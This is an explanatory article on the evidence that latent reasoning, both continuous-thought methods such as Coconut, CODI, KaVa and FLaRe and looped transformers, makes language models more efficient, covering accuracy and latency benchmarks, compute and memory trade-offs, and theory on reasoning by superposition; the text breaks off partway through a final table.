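# How strong the evidence is that latent reasoning makes language models more efficient

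## What latent reasoning is and how its efficiency is measured

In latent reasoning, a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, carries out the intermediate steps of a problem in its internal vectors of numbers instead of writing them as text. The usual method is chain of thought, in which the model writes out its working before it answers, sometimes at great length. Written reasoning has made models much better at mathematics and programming, but it is slow because a model produces text one piece at a time. Latent reasoning is meant to provide some of the same benefit with less delay. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) includes a table that describes written reasoning as verbose and expensive, and latent reasoning as "compact, faster, resource-efficient". That description combines several quantities that can move in opposite directions,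 and it covers two techniques that have little in common beyond the name.

### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or fragments of words). The model turns each token into a vector, called the hidden state, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then transforms the result. After the last layer, the model projects the hidden state back into the vocabulary, which gives a probability for every possible next token (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *The Latent Space*). It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass, and the model needs a full forward pass for every token it writes. To avoid repeating work, it stores each layer's attention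 data for earlier tokens in the KV cache.

Within a forward pass, information only moves up. A model with 60 layers has 60 opportunities to build one result on another, and nothing it works out in layer 60 can go back to layer 1. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put a number on this limit. They borrowed a measure from complexity theory, circuit depth, which is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations that have to happen one after another. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they calculated an upper bound of 11,662 operations. The depth of an ordinary transformer grows as

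$L(\log T + \log D)$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $T$ the number of tokens in the text and $D$ the width of the vectors. The logarithms are there because a machine can add up a thousand numbers in about ten rounds, by adding them in pairs. So a wider model or a longer prompt allows far more work side by side but hardly any more work in sequence. Only extra layers do much for that. A problem whose steps depend on one another, such as a long plan, can simply need more steps than one pass has room for.

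A chain of thought gets around the limit. The model takes each token it writes as input to the next pass, which can build on it, so writing a hundred tokens gives the model a hundred passes in sequence. Later passes can also use earlier hidden states through attention, but only the written token carries information from the top layer back to the bottom, and it carries little because it is a single choice from a fixed vocabulary.

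### Two families

Continuous-thought methods pass information from the model's last layer back to its first, as ordinary text generation does, but without turning it into a word. The best-known example is Coconut, from *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), which feeds the final hidden state back in as the next input. After a number of these steps, the model switches to text and writes its answer. *Reasoning Beyond Language*, a survey by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), sorts the many variants by the kind of vector they use: a hidden state, a weighted blend of the vectors for ordinary words, or a special vector that exists only for reasoning. In all of them, vectors replace written reasoning steps before the answer.

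Looped models do something else. They send each token through the same layers several times before producing any output. If $f$ stands for a block of $L$ layers, the model computes

$h^{(r)} = f(h^{(r-1)})$

for $r = 1$ up to $R$, and chooses the next token from the last result. The effective depth, meaning the number of layer applications a token goes through, is then $R \times L$, while the model stores the weights of only $L$ layers. Another name for the design is recurrent depth.

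A looped model still produces a token at the end of its loops, so it can write as long a chain of thought as any other model. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoopCoder-v2*, trained a programming model that runs its layers twice and has 7 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training sets). Without written reasoning, it scored 35.4% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. A version trained to write out its reasoning scored 62.3%, so written reasoning still helped a model that already looped.

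Chen and colleagues call the first family "horizontal" because it extends along the sequence of tokens, and the second "vertical" because it extends through the layers. The two differ in depth. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that a thousand steps of Coconut, a horizontal method, would make the unwritten part of the computation a thousand times as deep as one forward pass. Running 60 layers twice, as a vertical method might, gives about the depth of an ordinary 120-layer model.

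Evidence for one family is therefore not evidence for the other. Continuous-thought methods are an alternative to written reasoning, so the test is whether a handful of vectors can replace a few hundred words. With looped models, the comparison is to larger ordinary models, and the question is whether reusing weights helps as much as adding new ones. A small model that solves school arithmetic in six vectors is not evidence that looping is worthwhile in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Similarly, a looped model can beat others of its size without showing that written steps are unnecessary. The distinction matters for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the one reported case at the frontier, because the reports are about looping.

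Some designs combine looping with continuous thought. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) describes a model called LLoCoT that fills 64 slots with vectors, refines them all together by running the whole transformer over them twice, and then writes its answer. Because the vectors replace written reasoning, LLoCoT belongs with the continuous-thought methods and should be compared with chain of thought.

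### What "efficient" can mean

Tokens are the easiest thing to count, and many papers report them first, but they are only a loose guide to running time. In *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recommendation system, latent reasoning cut the output from 2,840 tokens per sample to 122, a factor of 23. Total running time fell by 71%, a factor of about 3.5. Time fell less than token count because the system also does work that does not shrink with the output, such as reading its input.

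A latent step takes about as long as a written one. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) tested this with two versions of a model that grades other models' answers. Both had to produce exactly 50 steps per sample, one in vectors and the other in words, and the runs took 45.7 and 46.5 seconds. Any time saved by this kind of latent reasoning has to come from taking fewer steps, so each vector must replace several words.

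For looped models, the token count instead understates the sequential work. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical construction in which each loop carries out one step of a simulated machine, so a model with eight loops completes eight steps for every token it writes. The model writes fewer tokens but does the same amount of sequential work.

Latency, the time from question to answer, can be measured to the start of the answer or to its end. Grau García and colleagues measured both on 128 programming prompts, comparing LLoCoT with the same base model trained to write its reasoning. The two were about equally accurate (63.6% and 63.2% on average over four tests). LLoCoT began its answer after 0.09 seconds instead of 3.17, about 35 times sooner, but finished after 11.47 seconds instead of 15.16, which is 24% sooner. Both models spent most of their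 time writing the answer, which improving the reasoning phase can't speed up. The untrained base model started its answer first, after 0.03 seconds, but finished last, after 22.59, because it wrote the longest answers.

Computation per answer is the number of arithmetic operations. LLoCoT used 1.6 times as many as written reasoning, and its peak memory use was 1.9 times as high. It was still faster because a graphics processor can work on 64 vectors at once but has to write words one by one. Testing with a single request also helped LLoCoT somewhat, because the processor then spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, and extra arithmetic adds little time. On a busy server, where each fetch serves many users' requests, the same arithmetic could add more time.

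Memory decides how many users can share. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoopKV*, use a simple model of the time a server takes to produce one token for each of $B$ requests:

$t(B) = t_{\text{fix}} + (W + B \cdot D)/BW$

$W$ is the amount of weight data the processor must read, $D$ the amount of KV cache it must read for each request, $BW$ its memory bandwidth and $t_{\text{fix}}$ a fixed overhead. The server reads the weights once for the whole batch, so each request's share of that reading shrinks as the batch grows. But each request needs its own cache, so the memory left for caches limits the batch size.

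Looping increases both the we

ights read and the cache stored per token. Zhou and colleagues worked with Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs 24 layers four times. It reads its 2.5 gigabytes of weights four times per token and stores 768 kibibytes of cache per token, four times what the same layers would need without loops. For a text of 8,192 tokens, the cache takes up 6 gibibytes for a single user, more than twice the size of the model's weights.

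The number of parameters determines how much memory the weights take up, and looped models look best on this measure. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its computation depends on the number of active parameters rather than the total.

Training compute is the computation used to make the model, and papers on efficient inference often leave it out. Chen and colleagues note that building latent reasoning into pretraining adds substantial computation, and that it then becomes hard to tell better reasoning from extra capacity. Methods that start from a finished model also require training compute. Before training LLoCoT, Grau García and colleagues had to train a separate pair of networks, each built on the same 1.7-billion-parameter model, to compress written reasoning into vectors. Their step counts and batch sizes imply that this earlier training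 used about 5.8 million examples, counting repeats, compared with 3 million for LLoCoT itself.

All of these numbers mean little without accuracy. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) defines an efficient latent thought as one that uses fewer resources than a written chain "at comparable accuracy", and its method reaches 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning in a quarter of the time. Whether 97% is comparable depends on the use and on what other methods could achieve in the same time. A model that writes a much shorter chain might lose just as little accuracy. A cleaner test is to give both methods the same time or the same computation and compare their accuracy.

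### A 22-layer stack run twice

*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a small open model, runs every token twice through a stack of 22 layers. Two ordinary models can serve as comparisons.

| | 22 layers, run once | 22 layers, run twice | 44 different layers, run once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of weights to store | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Layer applications per token | 22 | 44 | 44 |
| Layers of KV cache per token | 22 | 44 | 44 |

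The cache doubles because each layer receives different hidden states on the second pass and so produces a second set of keys and values to store. Training also takes more computation, because backpropagation must run through all 44 layer applications.

The looped model is the same size as the model on the left and probably more accurate. This is a parameter-matched comparison, which means the models have equal numbers of weights, regardless of how much computation each uses. It suits a phone or laptop that couldn't fit a bigger model. But *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (2026) warns that the second pass doubles the memory a simple implementation needs for reading a long prompt, which can be disastrous on a machine where the model shares memory with everything else.

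The looped model does the same amount of computation as the model on the right with half the weights, so it would not be surprising if it were less accurate. This comparison is compute-matched because the two models use the same amount of computation when they run. Researchers can also match computation in training, by keeping the ordinary model at 22 layers and using the saved computation to train it on roughly twice as much text. A developer with a fixed number of processors wants the result of a compute-matched comparison, because the developer pays for computation.

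Whether a model looks more efficient can depend on whether the comparison uses parameters or compute. Zhou and colleagues cite the finding that Ouro matches standard models with two to three times its parameters, which is an impressive saving in storage. But Ouro runs its layers four times, so each token takes roughly as much compute as it would in an ordinary model with four times the layers. Ouro therefore uses more compute than the standard models to reach the same quality.

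### Four tests

A reported efficiency gain has to pass four tests before it is good evidence about the models people use. One is whether the gain holds against a fair baseline. A looped model should be compared with an ordinary model that uses the same amount of computation, and a continuous-thought method with written reasoning that has been shortened with equal effort.

Another question is whether the efficiency gains hold on hard problems. Much of the research on continuous thoughts uses GSM8K, a collection of school word problems that take only a few steps to solve. A method that packs five steps into a few vectors may not work for five hundred, and written reasoning takes the most compute on long problems.

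Grau García and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the benefit carries over to larger models, because they tested only one model, with 1.7 billion parameters. The benefit could shrink if a large model already does in one pass what a small one needs extra steps to do, or it could grow.

The last test is whether latent reasoning saves more than it adds to the cost of training. A developer pays the training cost once and saves on every answer, so a method that is expensive to train can still pay for itself in a product with hundreds of millions of users, but not in a research model that answers a few thousand test questions.

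## Fewer steps but lower maths scores in small-model experiments

Most research on continuous thoughts builds on Coconut, which a team at Meta introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. The team tested it on GPT-2, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters. Coconut needed far fewer steps than written reasoning on all three tasks and was more accurate on two of them. On the third, school mathematics, it solved about a fifth fewer problems. Many later methods were designed to recover the lost accuracy while keeping the speed.

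### How Coconut replaces words with vectors

Ordinary text generation turns the last hidden state, $h_t$, into a token and uses that token's vector as the next input. Coconut skips the token, so in latent mode the next input is simply

$\text{input}_{t+1} = h_t$

A special marker after the question switches the model into latent mode, and a second marker switches it back to text. The Meta team tried letting the model decide when to stop, found that a fixed number of vectors worked about as well, and used that instead.

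An ordinary model has never received its own hidden states as input, so it has to learn to use them. Coconut first trains the model on ordinary written solutions, then replaces the written steps with hidden-state vectors in stages, starting from the first step. Each step is replaced by $c$ vectors, so at stage $k$ the model produces $k \times c$ vectors and writes out only the steps after the $k$-th. For GSM8K, Coconut uses $c = 2$ and three of these stages, followed by a last stage that removes any written steps left in longer solutions. The finished model produces six vectors for every problem, regardless of difficulty, and then writes its answer.

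Training scores the model only on the remaining text, so a vector has to help the model predict what comes next but doesn't have to encode the step it replaced. The method still depends on written solutions, and a version that skipped the stages did no better than a model that answered without reasoning.

### The GPT-2 results

The table gives accuracy, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets. Each vector counts as a token, so Coconut's 8.2 on GSM8K is six vectors plus an answer of about two tokens.

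| | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% (25.0) | 98.8% (92.5) | 77.5% (49.4) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8.2) | 99.8% (9.0) | 97.0% (14.2) |
| Answer with no reasoning | 16.5% (2.2) | 93.8% (3.0) | 76.7% (8.2) |

ProntoQA is a set of logic puzzles in which the model applies stated rules to decide whether a conclusion holds. GPT-2 gets 93.8% of them right with no reasoning, which leaves little room for one method to beat another.

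ProsQA, which the Meta team built, is harder. Its statements link made-up concepts, such as "lempus" and "sterpus", into a network with many dead ends, and the model has to find a route through it. GPT-2 with written reasoning often took a wrong branch early on and then made up a link to get out. The team attributes Coconut's much better score to the ability of a vector to represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written word represents only one. That may be right, but a model trained through the same stages and then given no vectors scored 95.5%. The baseline is also weak, because writing out the reasoning raised GPT-2's score by less than a point over answering immediately.

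GSM8K is the only one of the three tasks where written reasoning makes a large difference, and Coconut achieved about two-thirds of that gain. Coconut scored 34.1%, which is 17.6 points above a model that doesn't reason, while written reasoning scored 42.9%, or 26.4 points above. Summaries of the paper sometimes omit this gap. *Reflections on Neuralese*, a forum post about what latent reasoning would mean for AI safety, correctly reports that Coconut used a third to a tenth of the reasoning tokens, but overstates its accuracy by describing the result as "roughly equivalent performance".

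The Meta team partly tested whether a shorter written solution would have done as well as Coconut. They trained written-reasoning models to skip the first one, two or three steps, or all of them. These models lost accuracy quickly, whereas Coconut kept more of it for the same number of tokens. Dropping the opening steps is a crude way to shorten a solution, and a model that learned to be brief throughout might have lost less accuracy. But the written reasoning in this test was already short, at only 25 tokens, because the training set, GSM8K-Aug, has about 385,000 problems whose solutions contain only equations.

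### Attempts to close the gap

Coconut's vectors get very little guidance during training, because the only signal comes from the text that follows them. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, also suspected that the model forgets things between one stage and the next. Their method has no stages. A single model learns two tasks side by side: as teacher it writes out the solution and then the answer, and as student it produces six vectors and then the answer. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

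$\text{loss} = \alpha T + \beta S + \gamma D$

Here $T$ measures the errors in the teacher's task, $S$ measures those in the student's, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ weight the three terms. $D$ is the average difference between the teacher's and the student's hidden states at the colon in "The answer is:". By that point the teacher has processed the whole written solution, and minimising $D$ trains the student to reach the same state without it. Training one model to imitate another is called distillation, and in this case the same model is both teacher and student.

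On GPT-2, CODI nearly matched written reasoning on GSM8K, scoring 43.7% against 44.1%. Without $D$, it scored 24.5%. On Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, a newer and larger model, CODI was further behind, scoring 55.6% against 61.6% for written reasoning.

CODI still produces its vectors one at a time. Wu, Teng and Tu (2025), in *Parallel Continuous Chain-of-Thought with Jacobi Iteration*, kept its training method but changed how the vectors come about. Their version, PCCoT, opens 24 slots at once and updates all of them together. In each round, a slot takes as its input what the slot before it produced in the round before:

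$\text{input}_i^{(t+1)} = h_{i-1}^{(t)}$

With as many rounds as slots, this would give the same result as producing the vectors one by one. Wu and colleagues stop after three extra rounds, which is faster and was slightly more accurate. PCCoT scored 49.5% on GPT-2, more than five points above written reasoning, but 53.4% on the 1-billion-parameter Llama, more than eight points below written reasoning.

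The GPT-2 win is somewhat doubtful because Wu and colleagues took their written-reasoning score of 44.1% from the CODI paper instead of training that baseline themselves. When they trained a one-at-a-time method much like CODI, it scored 48.2%, while Shen and colleagues had reported 43.7% for CODI. Differences in set-up therefore seem to add several points, and the written baseline did not benefit from them. The Llama result may owe little to the vectors, because the model scored 52.4% with the same distillation and no vectors, and PCCoT's 24 slots added about one point.

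*KaVa* (Kuzina, Whatmough and colleagues, 2025) built on PCCoT by giving every slot a target to imitate. As the teacher works through a written solution, it produces a KV cache with an entry for each token. If the cache has more than 24 entries, an algorithm ranks them by how much the answer draws on them and how little they duplicate one another, then keeps the top 24 in each part of each layer. The student learns to match its own cache to the trimmed one. This raised the score on the 1-billion-parameter Llama to 56.5%.

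FLaRe, which Ouali and colleagues published in October 2026, separates the problem into two parts. First, a pair of networks learns to compress a written solution into eight vectors of 512 numbers each, and to expand them into text again. Then the language model learns to generate those eight vectors from the question alone. It does this by flow matching, a technique better known from image generation. During training, the compressed solution $\bar{z}$ is mixed with random noise $\epsilon$,

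$z_t = (1 - t)\,\epsilon + t\,\bar{z}$

and the model learns to predict $\bar{z} - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the solution. Given a new question, it starts from pure noise at $t = 0$, moves in the predicted direction in a chosen number of steps until $t = 1$, and then writes its answer from the result.

More faithful compression can lower accuracy further. With 32 vectors instead of eight, an early version of the compressor could restore 99.4% of solutions word for word, up from 96.8%, but the language model's accuracy fell from 47.1% to 25.4%. The more detail the vectors preserve, the more the model has to generate from the question before it has worked anything out.

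In a second stage of training, the model generates eight attempts at each of 100,000 new questions. The expanding network turns them into readable solutions, and the model trains on those that reach the right answer. It also learns to answer from vectors it generated itself, which are always noisier than compressed solutions. Together these changes raised FLaRe's score on the 1-billion-parameter Llama from 55.3% to 59.1%.

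### The gap at different model sizes

Ouali and colleagues compared the methods on three models. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K in per cent. Some scores come from their own training runs, some from other groups' released models and some from the original papers.

| | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B | Llama 3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 59.7 | 62.5 | 72.4 |
| FLaRe | 53.8 | 59.1 | 65.2 |
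| KaVa | 46.9 | 56.5 | 65.7 |
| CODI | 39.1 | 55.6 | 59.5 |
| PCCoT | 30.6 | 53.4 | 57.4 |
| Coconut | 28.2 | 36.1 | 45.3 |
| Answer with no reasoning | 27.3 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| Gap between written reasoning and the best latent method | 5.9 | 3.4 | 6.7 |

Later methods have clearly improved on Coconut, which scores only about a point higher than not reasoning on the two smaller models. Written reasoning still scores higher at every size. The gap goes from 5.9 points to 3.4 and then up to 6.7, so there is no steady trend, and three sizes from two model families would be weak evidence for one anyway.

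Other comparisons do show the gap growing with model size. Kuzina and colleagues trained their own written-reasoning baselines for two of the same three models and took the third baseline from earlier work. KaVa scored 3.7, 5.1 and 7.5 points below these baselines, from the smallest model to the largest. CODI and PCCoT both did much better relative to written reasoning on GPT-2 than on Llama.

The two papers disagree mainly because of their results for the smallest model. Kuzina and colleagues report 50.6% for Qwen2.5-0.5B with written reasoning, while Ouali and colleagues report 59.7% and note the difference. FLaRe's 53.8% is about three points above the first baseline and six points below the second. Since two attempts to train the same baseline differed by about nine points, a difference of two or three points between model sizes doesn't mean much.

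FLaRe's gap might also be wider in a stricter comparison. FLaRe trained on 216,000 extra solutions written by a 32-billion-parameter model, and on 100,000 new questions in its second stage, while the written-reasoning baselines trained only on GSM8K-Aug. In a test on the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the extra solutions alone raised FLaRe's score by about two points, but nobody knows how they would have affected written reasoning.

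LOTUS, a method not in the table, is the strongest evidence that the gap between latent and written reasoning doesn't have to grow with model size. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), who introduce it in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, agree that earlier latent methods fall further behind as models get larger. But LOTUS came within one point of written reasoning on the 3-billion-parameter Llama. Like PCCoT, it opens a set of slots and runs the whole model over them several times. The main difference is that LOTUS trains each slot to predict one particular token of the written solution, which gives the model almost as much guidance as learning to write the solution out. At test time it answers directly from the vectors without writing the tokens. If the result holds up, the earlier methods needed better training at 3 billion parameters.

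All of these scores are for problems much like the training data. GSM8K-Hard uses the GSM8K test questions with larger numbers. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the best latent methods in Ouali and colleagues' comparison scored 15.2% on this test, and written reasoning scored 20.8%. Latent reasoning therefore reached less than three-quarters of the written score, compared with nine-tenths on GSM8K. On SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, KaVa came within a percentage point of written reasoning. In these few tests, the models seem to gain more from writing out the arithmetic when it is harder. None of these papers' main results cover models above 3 billion parameters or maths beyond school level.

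### Speed, one question at a time

Ouali and colleagues timed the methods on the 1-billion-parameter Llama, running one question at a time on a single consumer graphics card. Each time is the median over 100 questions, measured from the question to the end of the answer. The last column is recalculated against the written-reasoning score in their main accuracy comparison.

| | GSM8K accuracy | Time | Speedup | Share of 59.3% | Share of 62.5% |
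|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 59.3% | 267 ms | 1.0× | 100% | |
| Coconut | 36.0% | 104 ms | 2.6× | 61% | 58% |
| CODI | 55.6% | 136 ms | 2.0× | 94% | 89% |
| PCCoT | 54.1% | 69 ms | 3.9× | 91% | 87% |
| FLaRe, 2 steps | 57.4% | 68 ms | 3.9× | 97% | 92% |
| FLaRe, 20 steps | 59.1% | 461 ms | 0.6× | nearly 100% | 95% |
| Answer with no reasoning | 30.3% | 40 ms | 6.7× | 51% | 48% |

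The paper's headline figure is that FLaRe reaches 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning in a quarter of the time. The 97% comes from the models timed in the latency appendix, where FLaRe used two steps and scored 57.4%, while a written-reasoning model released by another group scored 59.3%. The ratio is lower in the paper's accuracy comparison, at about 95%. There, FLaRe used 20 steps and scored 59.1%, while a written-reasoning model that Ouali and colleagues trained themselves scored 62.5%.

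The fast version of FLaRe reaches 92% of the better written-reasoning model's score. The accurate version, with 20 steps, takes 1.7 times as long as writing the reasoning out, because each step needs two forward passes and the written solutions are only about 28 tokens long. The accuracy in the main comparison and the headline speed therefore come from different settings. FLaRe with five steps is a reasonable compromise, scoring 58.5% in half the time written reasoning takes.

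PCCoT and FLaRe are faster than CODI because they process all their vectors at once. Grau García and colleagues timed their own method, LLoCoT, alongside NF-CoT, which produces its vectors one by one. NF-CoT's reasoning phase took 64 steps and 1.98 seconds, compared with about 82 steps and 2.47 seconds for written reasoning. LLoCoT's reasoning phase took two passes over all its slots and 0.06 seconds.

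The measured speedup also depends on how wordy the written reasoning is. In Shen and colleagues' timings on the 1-billion-parameter Llama, CODI took 0.27 seconds per problem, while written reasoning took 0.73 seconds with equations and 1.62 seconds with full sentences. CODI was therefore 2.7 times as fast as equations and 6 times as fast as sentences. But switching from sentences to equations made written reasoning more than twice as fast and raised its accuracy from 54.1% to 61.6%, without any latent reasoning. The 6.9-fold speedup that Fan and colleagues report for LOTUS's thinking phase against written sentences likewise shrinks to 2.5-fold against equations. The choice of baseline also affects accuracy comparisons. KaVa beat written sentences on the 1-billion-parameter Llama, 55.7% to 53.2%, but equations would have beaten KaVa. Many subjects have no notation as compact as that of arithmetic,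 and for those the comparison with sentences may be more relevant.

Software strongly affects timings this short. In Shen and colleagues' tests, written reasoning took 0.73 seconds on an A100, a data-centre processor. The same kind of solution took Ouali and colleagues little more than a third as long on a gaming card, even though the A100 is faster, so most of the difference must come from the code. CODI's speedup was 2.7-fold in one set-up and 2.0-fold in the other.

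GSM8K is also a favourable test for latent reasoning because its answers are single numbers, so almost all the time goes into the reasoning that these methods shorten. The total saving is much smaller when the answer is a long text, as in the programming tests of LLoCoT. Latent reasoning can still be faster when many requests run at once. Wu and colleagues timed GPT-2 on batches of 100 questions, leaving out the time to write the answer. PCCoT took 0.199 seconds, while written reasoning took 1.353 seconds, almost seven times as long. GPT-2 is so small that even 100 requests probably leave much of a modern processor idle, so the speedup might be smaller for a larger model.

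None of the latent methods became much more accurate when Ouali and colleagues ran them with more computation than in training. Coconut's accuracy stayed flat, CODI lost about a point with twice as many vectors, and PCCoT fell from 54.1% with three rounds to 42.8% with twelve. FLaRe improved, but only from 56.7% with one step to 59.1% with 20. Ouali and colleagues also added noise to get 16 different attempts from Coconut, CODI and PCCoT, but the most common answer was never more accurate than the original one. Written-reasoning models, by contrast, can often give better answers when they generate more tokens.

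### A larger latent model against a smaller one that writes

A developer could use the time saved by latent reasoning to run a bigger model. If a large model that reasons in vectors is as fast as a small one that writes out its reasoning, the fair comparison is between those two, and the accuracy gap at equal size matters less. The published numbers allow a rough version of this comparison with the two Llama models. A comparison across families would mostly measure how good the original models are, because Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters does nearly as well with written reasoning as Llama with 1 billion.

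The estimate needs three assumptions:

- A forward pass takes time in proportion to the number of parameters. The larger Llama has about 2.6 times as many as the smaller one (3.2 billion against 1.2 billion).
- KaVa runs as fast as PCCoT, since it uses the same 24 slots and the same number of rounds.
- PCCoT's 3.9-fold speedup, which Ouali and colleagues measured at 1 billion parameters, also holds at 3 billion.

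| | GSM8K accuracy | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, written reasoning | 62.5% | 267 ms (measured) |
| Llama 3B, KaVa | 65.7% | about 180 ms (267 × 2.6 / 3.9) |
| Llama 3B, written reasoning | 72.4% | about 690 ms (267 × 2.6) |

On these assumptions, the larger model with latent reasoning is about a third faster than the smaller one with written reasoning, and three points more accurate. That is a better result for latent reasoning than any of the comparisons at equal size. The accuracy advantage is uncertain, because GSM8K has only 1,319 test questions and each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The time advantage seems a little more certain. The 1-billion-parameter Llama has ten times as many parameters as GPT-2, but Shen and colleagues found that written reasoning took only about four times as long with it, so assuming that time grows in proportion to size may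 overestimate the larger model's time.

The result depends heavily on the choice of method. For the larger model to be as fast as the smaller model writing out its reasoning, a latent method has to be at least 2.6 times faster than writing. CODI, with its 2.0-fold speedup, would make the larger model slower than the smaller one and less accurate (59.5% against 62.5%). FLaRe's 65.2% at 3 billion parameters came from the slow setting with 20 steps, which would take more than a second. LOTUS looks best. It would take about as long as the smaller model's written reasoning, and it would be roughly nine points more accurate than the smaller model if the written baseline it nearly matched was close to the 72% or 73% that the other papers report. Fan and colleagues measured its 2.5-fold speedup at 3 billion parameters, so the third assumption isn't needed, but they timed only the thinking phase.

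The comparisons so far measure efficiency by how long one user waits. If we count arithmetic operations instead, the result reverses. KaVa passes 24 slots through the model three times, which takes about as much work as processing 72 tokens, while a written solution takes about 27 tokens. On a model 2.6 times as large, KaVa's reasoning phase therefore uses about seven times as much arithmetic as the small model's written solution. With a single user, the extra work adds almost no time, but on a busy server the small model that writes out its solution could well be the more efficient of the two. The larger model's weights also take up 2.6 times as much memory, however few steps it needs.

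## Theory and causal tests of where the gains come from

In theory, the vectors a model uses as continuous thoughts could each hold several possible next steps, as the Meta team suggested for ProsQA. With such a mixture, called a superposition, the model might follow many branches of a problem at once and finish in fewer steps. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* that a small transformer can work this way on one kind of problem. Later experiments suggest that pretrained language models mostly don't work this way, and that their gains on logic puzzles have another cause.

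### A proof for searching a graph

The problem is directed graph reachability. A directed graph consists of $n$ points, called nodes, with one-way links between them. The model gets a list of the links, a starting node and two candidate nodes, and has to identify the one candidate that can be reached from the start. ProsQA, the puzzle set on which Coconut beat written reasoning, is the same problem in words.

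Let $V_c$ be the set of nodes within $c$ steps of the start, and $u_v$ the vector for node $v$. In the proof, thought number $c$ is

$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$

which is an equal mixture of all the nodes within $c$ steps. Two layers are enough to get from one thought to the next. The first layer copies the two ends of each link into the vector of a token that marks the link. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every link that starts at a node in the mixture, and adds the node at the other end. A small network then filters out faint traces of other nodes and evens out the weights. This is breadth-first search, in which the whole frontier advances one step at a time. Once the number of thoughts reaches the graph's diameter $D$, the greatest distance between any two connected nodes, the mixture contains every reachable node. The model then picks whichever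 candidate is in it.

The best known method for written reasoning in a transformer with a fixed number of layers takes on the order of $n^2$ steps, where $n$ is the number of nodes in the graph. For a graph with 50 nodes and a diameter of six, that would be about 2,500 written steps, compared with six latent thoughts, ignoring constant factors.

But nobody has proved that written reasoning needs $n^2$ steps, and Zhu and colleagues leave that question for future work. Their comparison also fixes the number of layers, but they cite an earlier result that a transformer can solve the problem if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input size. If every few layers double the length of the paths the model has worked out, three doublings cover paths of up to eight steps. The longest paths in ProsQA have six steps, so GPT-2's 12 layers may be enough to solve these puzzles in a single forward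 pass.

The proof also assumes that the vectors for different tokens are all perpendicular to one another. This requires at least one dimension per token, and the construction uses about three. GPT-2 has some 50,000 tokens but only 768 dimensions, so it can't meet this assumption. Zhu and colleagues point out that nearly perpendicular vectors might work in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

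### Whether training finds this solution

The proof shows that suitable weights exist. Training searches for weights by making small changes that reduce the error, and the weights change little once the error is low. If there is an easier way to get the right answers, training may find it first and never reach the superposition.

A follow-up paper by much the same team, *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025), examines the training process. Its analysis covers a simplified second layer and assumes that the first layer already copies the links correctly and that all earlier thoughts are right. A single number, $\mu$, measures how strongly a thought attends to the links that leave its own nodes. Under training it changes at the rate

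$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = \frac{\alpha}{n\sqrt{K}}\left(d^* - F(\mu)\right)$

Here $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning, $K$ is the number of nodes in the current thought, and $d^*$ is the number of links from those nodes to the correct next node. $F(\mu)$ is the same count averaged over all nodes, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. As $\mu$ grows, the model gives more probability to the nodes with the most incoming links, so $F(\mu)$ rises. If some other node has more incoming links than the correct one, $F(\mu)$ eventually reaches $d^*$ and $\mu$ stops growing. The model then spreads probability over several branches instead of putting it all on the best-connected node. If the correct node is the best connected, $\mu$ grows without limit.

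Small models trained from scratch on the task seem to learn this. In the first paper, a two-layer model with continuous thoughts solved almost every problem in a subset of ProsQA, while the same model solved about 75% with written reasoning or with no reasoning. Guessing would get 50%. A 12-layer model with written reasoning reached only 83%.

An independent group, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), reported similar results in *The Illusion of Superposition?*. They trained similar two-layer models and removed their latent thoughts at test time, which cut accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. The thoughts gave substantial probability to wrong neighbouring nodes as well as to the correct next one, as expected of a superposition. Width mattered more than depth. With about 15 million parameters each, a model with two layers and 768 dimensions scored 96.0%, while one with 12 layers and 320 dimensions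 scored 72.4%. This fits the theory, since representing a mixture of many nodes requires enough dimensions.

However, these models had a vocabulary of about 40 symbols and were never trained on ordinary text. They satisfy the theorem's assumptions far better than a language model does.

### Coconut without its thoughts

The Coconut model that did so well on ProsQA was a pretrained GPT-2. The ablations in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, which remove parts of the method to see how much each contributes, already cast doubt on the superposition account. The Meta team trained one version by removing the written steps in the same stages, but put no thoughts in their place. Another version used pause tokens, identical placeholders that give the model extra positions to compute in without passing a result from the last layer back to the first.

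| Accuracy | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
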